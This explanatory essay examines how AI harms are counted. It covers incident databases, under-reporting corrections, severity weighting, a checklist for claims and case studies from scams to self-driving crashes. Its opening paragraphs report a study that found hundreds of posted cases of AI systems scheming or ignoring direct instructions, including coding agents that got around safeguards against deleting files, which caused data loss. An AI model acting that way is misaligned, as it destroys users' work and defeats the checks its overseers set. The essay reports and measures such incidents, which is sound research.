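Some users post evidence when an AI system misbehaves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots of AI conversations and links to them. They were looking for *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues a goal that its user or developer doesn't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Software screened 183,420 of these transcripts, scored the promising ones, kept those that scored at least five out of nine, and removed duplicates. This left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

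AIID added 217 entries of every kind between November 2025 and April 2026, less than a third as many as the 698 incidents found in the search of X. The comparison is rough because the two use different standards. An agent that misled its user without causing harm would count in the search of X but probably not in AIID. Still, many of the 698 incidents did cause harm, though none was catastrophic. For example, some coding agents got around safeguards against deleting important files, and the files were lost. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news stories tend to miss such technical cases.

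The study found 4.9 times as many incidents in its last month as in its first. Posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. However, the study has no count of the tasks people gave their agents, so the agents may have been doing more work.

Posts on X are more likely to record failures that affect people who use AI in their work or are interested in AI safety. Both groups are well represented there, and they know how to recognise an agent's misbehaviour and enjoy discussing it. A pensioner who received bad advice about a tax form is unlikely to post a transcript. The search also used words associated with scheming, so it would miss most honest mistakes. The results are therefore much better evidence about disobedient agents than about chatbot errors.

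### Choosing a severity threshold

Estimates of how often AI fails its users depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI found that chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. If only factual errors count as failures, the rate falls to nearly 36 per cent.

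Incomplete answers cause a similar problem. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters incomplete information. De la Fuente and colleagues exclude incomplete answers from the 12 per cent that could seriously mislead, but their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Including these answers raises the share that are potentially harmful to closer to 29 per cent.

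If researchers counted every wrong answer, failures toward users would outnumber every other harm simply because people use chatbots so much, and the total would be almost useless for working out who suffers. ChatGPT alone handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to figures Potts and Sudhof cite. If only one message in a thousand led to a wrong answer, ChatGPT would give 2.6 million wrong answers a day, about 1,500 times as many as all the incidents AIID has ever numbered.

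A more useful threshold is based on what happened to the person. Suppose people ask chatbots a million questions about voting and the audit's rates apply. About 290,000 answers would be flawed, and 120,000 would be seriously misleading. If one in ten people who receive a misleading answer acts on it without checking, and one in 20 of those people loses the chance to vote as a result, 600 people would lose their vote. The last two rates are invented, but the example shows how the number of harmed users can be nearly 500 times smaller than the number of flawed answers.

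AIID's rule is a sensible starting point because it requires harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. A researcher could report two totals, one covering deaths, serious injuries and ruinous financial losses, and a second that adds moderate harms such as a lost vote, a week of illness or a month's work deleted. The researcher would have to apply the same thresholds to conflicts among parties. If a misleading answer that nobody acted on counts as a failure toward a user, then every scam call that the recipient hung up on should count as a conflict.

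Separate totals would also show changes that a single count hides. Trout and colleagues observe that the worst incidents have become more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. A rise in deaths would stand out in the total for serious harm, even if better models had greatly reduced the number of wrong answers.

The hardest number to find is the share of people who act on a bad answer. Audits don't measure it, and logs show what a user did only if the user returns to describe it. To estimate this share, researchers could recruit several thousand chatbot users, check the answers they receive about health, money or voting, and ask them a month later what they did. The researchers would have to correct any dangerous answer immediately, so the study would work only for moderate harms, but news coverage and lawsuits are most likely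 to miss those.

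## Adjusting the division for unequal reporting

A database can miss nearly all user failures and still show the right balance between user failures and conflicts if it misses conflicts at the same rate. If it holds one in 1,000 of each, 40,000 user failures and 60,000 conflicts become 40 and 60 entries, and the split stays the same. To correct the division, a researcher therefore needs an estimate of how many conflicts went unrecorded, as well as the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations about self-harm in 2025.

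### The correction formula

Let *U* be the true number of user failures and *C* the true number of conflicts. Let *a* be the recording probability of a user failure and *b* that of a conflict. The database will then hold about *u* = *U* × *a* user failures and *c* = *C* × *b* conflicts. Dividing each recorded number by its recording probability gives back the true number, so *U* = *u*/*a* and *C* = *c*/*b*. The true ratio is therefore:

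*U*/*C* = (*u*/*c*) × (*b*/*a*)

The last term, *b*/*a*, is the probability that a conflict is recorded divided by the probability that a user failure is. If a database records 40 user failures for every 60 conflicts, the recorded ratio is 0.67, and the correction works out as follows.

| *b*/*a* | True ratio of user failures to conflicts | True share of user failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 6% |
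| 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 87% |

The true split is even when *b*/*a* equals *c*/*u*, which is 1.5 here. Even if nobody knows *b*/*a*, this break-even value shows how unequal the recording has to be for a claim about the true split to hold. For the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026, the break-even value lies between 2.2 (42 user failures and 91 conflicts) and 11.4 (9 and 103), depending on how a coder settles the doubtful cases. If the user failures behind that batch really outnumbered the conflicts, conflicts were at least 2.2 times as likely to become entries.

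Bystander accidents have their own recording probability. To correct all three categories, a researcher divides each count by its recording probability and then calculates each category's share of the corrected total.

The probabilities are easy to misjudge because they are averages over everything in a category, including the cases nobody sees. If there were 100 deepfakes of politicians, each with a 50 per cent chance of becoming an entry, and 100,000 scam calls, each with a 0.01 per cent chance, the database would hold about 50 deepfakes and 10 scam calls. Someone browsing it would mostly see famous deepfakes and might conclude that conflicts are well recorded, even though only about 0.06 per cent of them would be. Li and colleagues suspect a similar mixture in their own data, where sensational deepfakes may be over-reported while people deliberately hide their unsanctioned use of AI at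 work and in universities.

### Scam victims who never complain

Fraud is one of the easier private conflicts to measure because victims can complain to the authorities. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to give separate figures for AI. It counted 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. The FBI says both figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

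In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many Americans lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. They found 21 matching AIID entries for 2025. That year the FBI received about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, or roughly 210 for each entry. The average loss was about $144,000.

Research that Mengesha and colleagues cite suggests that only 4.8 per cent of the victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. Dividing 4,400 by 0.048 gives about 92,000 victims. Mengesha and colleagues start instead from the 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and estimate about 1.24 million victims.

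Both numbers are rough. The 4.8 per cent comes from surveys done between 2005 and 2017, and people who lose $144,000 probably complain more often than people who lose $50. The higher number also rests on the assumption that AI played a part in every case of this type of fraud, while the lower number leaves out victims who never realised a video was fake.

If each of the 21 entries represents one case, AIID recorded between 0.0017 and 0.023 per cent of these scams. AIID's six individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm in the same year are the natural comparison. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as a user failure.

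| What counts as a user failure | Number in 2025 | Share recorded | *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful conversation | 4 million | 0.00015% | 11 to 150 |
| Conversations that ended in injury or death, if these were one in 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.15% | 0.01 to 0.15 |

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented. But the two kinds of harm would be equally well recorded only if between one in 150 and one in 11 harmful conversations ended in injury or death, which seems far too many. The second row is also the fairer comparison, because losing $144,000 is much closer in seriousness to an injury than to reading a bad answer. These two cases suggest that, for serious harm, scams are recorded less completely than user failures, and correcting for that would lower the share of user failures.

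This comparison covers only one kind of conflict and one kind of user failure, self-harm. Journalists and lawyers probably now look harder for self-harm than for any other user failure, so a comparison with bad medical or financial advice might well give the opposite result.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Surveys can find victims who never complained. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that, across 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers. In some countries, one child in 25 said this had happened to them.

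In a sample of 1,000, one in 25 is 40 children. If 1 per cent of unaffected children said yes by mistake, about ten of the 40 would be errors, so most of the reported cases would still be real. In countries with lower rates, errors could make up a much larger part of the total. The survey also misses some cases, since children can't report images they don't know about.

For adults, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites a survey in which 1.2 per cent of respondents said that somebody had made sexual deepfakes of them without their consent. Men reported this more often than women. According to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), most victims of image-based sexual abuse don't go to the police.

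The databases contain very little of this. Jiao and colleagues' study of incidents involving children found 447 cases of sexualisation or sexual exploitation across AIM, AIAAIC and AIID, not all of them deepfakes. That is one case for about every 2,700 children in UNICEF's estimate for a single year. Some incidents involve a whole class of pupils, but that explains only a small part of the difference. No survey of similar quality has asked users whether a chatbot has harmed them, so researchers know less about how much bad advice the databases miss than about how many deepfakes they miss.

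Reports of child abuse material are much harder to convert into a number of victims. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of online child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the rest, more than 145,000 concerned people who used AI to alter or engage with an abusive file, and more than 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made material. In 2024 and 2025 combined, investigators identified just over 275 children as direct victims of such material.

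Neither the 1.5 million nor the 275 measures how many children were harmed. Most of the reports can't be linked to a child, and the 275 are only the children who were identified. Conflicts can also go unattributed to AI. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the files had labelled only about 11,000.

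### Wrongful arrests and cyberattacks

When police arrest the wrong person because of a facial-recognition error, the victim may never find out that software was involved. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, lists the 14 American cases publicly known by April 2026. The latest case added was that of Kimberlee Williams, whom police had arrested almost five years earlier. According to Yu and Wessler, when the Maryland police applied for the warrant, they didn't tell the court that they had relied on facial recognition.

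The list was already incomplete when it was published. It includes two arrests from 2024, but not that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested that year over a fraudulent cheque. Adding his arrest raises the 2024 count from two to three. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank, and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead.

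Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the true number of such arrests and gave up. AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the 2024 entries represented between 15 and 71 people. Federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody has counted the searches by state and local police, who make most of them. Only a few arrests are documented each year, so the known figures differ by about four orders of magnitude. The probability that such an arrest is recorded is unknown, whether a coder classifies it as a bystander accident or a conflict.

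They reached the same conclusion about AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial companies. AIID had one matching incident in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year. A yearly survey by the telecoms company Verizon counted 117 and then 50 confirmed data breaches at large financial organisations, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall from 117 to 50 is probably due to changes in who supplied the data. None of the sources gives the number of breaches that involved AI, but Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly every sophisticated attack now does. If they are right, AIID recorded at most a few per cent of the breaches.

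The appendix lists three of its four cases as "unclassifiable", meaning that the data couldn't show whether harm was rising faster than exposure: the cyberattacks, the arrests and the deepfake investment scams. (The paper's discussion mentions a classifiable case about voice-cloning fraud, but the appendix has no such case.) In all three unclassifiable cases, the people or companies harmed were typically not the ones using the AI, so data are poor on harm to third parties as well as on user failures. Adding the missing user failures while treating the recorded conflicts as complete will therefore overstate the share of user failures.

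### Crash reports and known mileage

The fourth case in the appendix, crashes of automated vehicles, is the only one with a firm count of harm. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, whether or not journalists have noticed them. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes that caused injury or certain kinds of property damage, if a self-driving system was switched on within 30 seconds of the crash.

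Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with mileage figures from the industry.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes of self-driving vehicles | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

The method gave a weight of 91 per cent to the conclusion that exposure rose while harm per mile fell, but only 59 per cent for chatbots and self-harm.

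The mileage is less certain than the crash count, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles travel. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 figure by scaling up the mileage announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. The crash rate falls whichever estimate is used throughout. Using 68 per cent would give about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million miles, and using 49 per cent would give about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million miles.

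The reporting rules also changed partway through the comparison. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that, from 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was below $1,000. The new rules also reduced duplicate reports of the same crash from different companies. Both changes would lower the 2025 count even if driving had become no safer. At the 2024 rate, however, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports. To explain the whole drop, the new rules would have had to remove some 740 reports in half a year, more than the total for 2024.

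AIID probably records less than about 7 per cent of the self-driving crashes that companies report. Companies reported about 255 such crashes per quarter in 2025, while AIID's May-to-July 2026 batch had only 18 entries about robots, vehicles and physical safety, several of which concern delivery robots or other countries. Even a recording rate of 1 per cent would be more than 40 times the highest estimate for deepfake investment scams. Greater severity can't explain the difference, because most of the reported crashes damaged property and injured nobody.

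Even compulsory reporting doesn't cover harm to users and bystanders equally. Robotaxis send their operators detailed data, so the operator usually learns of a crash at once. Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, are mostly in privately owned cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and that companies with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Companies also have to report only the more serious crashes of these cars. The person most at risk from a faulty driver-assistance system is often the driver using it, so some failures toward users are harder to find than harm to strangers.

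The public can't always see who was hurt or how, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep their written description of a crash confidential. Consumer Reports raised concerns about this in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026). A researcher sorting these crashes into user failures and bystander accidents would have to leave some undecided. Consumer Reports also argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the revised rules did too little about companies that under-report.

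### When comparing periods removes a bias

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out, so we can measure relative change in the division even if nobody knows the recording probabilities. Suppose the recorded split moves from 40 user failures and 60 conflicts to 50 of each. The recorded ratio of user failures to conflicts has risen from 0.67 to 1, or by half. If *b*/*a* stayed the same, the true ratio also rose by half, whatever *b*/*a* was.

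Let *b*/*a* be the reporting rate for conflicts divided by the rate for user failures. If it stayed constant, it doesn't affect the proportional change in the ratio of user failures to conflicts, but it does affect the percentages. With *b*/*a* at 1, the share of user failures rose from 40 to 50 per cent. With *b*/*a* at 10, it rose from 87 to 91 per cent, which most people would consider little change. If *b*/*a* instead fell from 10 to 6.7 over the same period, perhaps because lawyers had begun looking for chatbot victims, the true split didn't change.

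Recording can change far more abruptly than that. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) announced that reports connected with generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, a 64-fold increase. For the full year, they rose from 67,000 to 1.5 million, about 22-fold. A later version of NCMEC's page leaves out Amazon's reports and gives a 2025 total of just over 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. Amazon's reports therefore account for most of the apparent increase in a conflict that involves thousands of offenders.

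News-based databases change more gradually, and possibly in two directions at once. In a study of insurance for AI agents, Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index combined AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. It nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 while use rose about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

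Trout and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting could distort this result. As the public pays more attention to AI, people report more incidents to AIID, which makes harm seem to grow with use. But as AI becomes routine, each incident is less newsworthy, and more of them go unreported. The researchers suspect that the growing under-reporting "heavily dominates". If the chance of recording an incident halved over the two years, incidents per unit of use really fell by about 60 per cent, not 80.

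They also recalculated the result after leaving out one or two data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. This shows that no single series produces the decline, but not how much the recording probabilities changed. The other series also have biases that change over time. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on how many lawyers want such cases.

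Changes in attention may not affect reports of user failures and conflicts equally. Journalists may have lost interest in celebrity deepfakes in the same years that they began to cover deaths linked to chatbots. That would lower *b* and raise *a*, and the recorded share of user failures would grow even if the true share had stayed the same. Anyone comparing two periods should at least check whether the same outlets, courts and editors supplied the entries in both.

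### Weighting by people affected and by severity

Counting the people affected instead of the entries can reverse the result twice. The ranges that Mengesha and colleagues assigned to AIID entries give these totals for two kinds of harm in 2025.

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Deepfake investment scams | Conflicts' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 12 | 21 | 64% |
| Lowest number of harms | 10,014 | 23 | 0.2% |
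| Highest number of harms | 110,025 | 970,166 | 90% |

Conflicts among parties have more entries than failures toward users. Failures toward users account for almost all the harm under the lowest estimates, but conflicts account for nine-tenths of it under the highest. These estimates combine different units. Many of the people counted under self-harm showed signs of suicidal thoughts but did not necessarily come to harm through a chatbot, while the scam figures are meant to count people who lost money.

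Weighting by severity requires somebody to decide how many financial losses are as bad as one death. In an invented example, 60 recorded conflicts consist of 58 financial losses and two deaths, and 40 recorded user failures consist of 30 financial losses and ten deaths. If a death counts *w* times as much as a financial loss, the conflicts score 58 + 2*w* and the user failures score 30 + 10*w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 3.5. Nearly everybody would give a death more weight than that, so the user failures would score higher even though there are fewer of them.

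But deaths are also much more likely than financial losses to enter the database. If it records one death in ten and one financial loss in 1,000, the true figures are 58,000 losses and 20 deaths from conflicts, and 30,000 losses and 100 deaths from user failures. The totals are now equal at *w* = 350. Someone who thinks a death is 100 times as bad as a financial loss would conclude from the recorded figures that user failures do more harm, but from the corrected figures that conflicts do. Analysts therefore have to correct the counts separately for each level of severity before weighting them. Otherwise, they apply the higher weight for deaths to a count that news coverage has already inflated relative to financial losses.

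### A checklist for published claims

Somebody who reads that AI mostly fails its users, or mostly does harm where interests conflict, can test the claim with these questions:

1. What is the unit? Entries, events, reports and victims can each give a different answer, and a claim that mixes them can't be checked.
2. Where did the awkward cases go? Look for bystander accidents, chatbots that seek engagement, and false citations in court papers. If the result changes when they move to another category, the claim should say so.
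3. Is the threshold for harm the same for user failures and for conflicts?
4. What is the break-even value? Divide the recorded conflicts by the recorded user failures. For a claim that user failures are really the majority, *b*/*a* has to be higher than this number.
5. Is there evidence about unrecorded cases of both kinds? An estimate of millions of missing user failures is only half of the correction.
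6. Are the examples typical of their category? A viral deepfake says little about scam calls, and a chatbot death that led to a lawsuit says little about ordinary bad advice.
7. If the claim is about a trend, what else changed? Check for new reporting rules, a single company that began sending reports, a wave of lawsuits, or an editor who searched one country's press.
8. Do the weights decide the result? Try counting a death as ten, 100 and 1,000 financial losses, after correcting each level of severity for how often it goes unrecorded.
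9. Does the claim come with a range? If the plausible values of *b*/*a* lie on both sides of the break-even value, the counts can't settle which kind of harm is more common.
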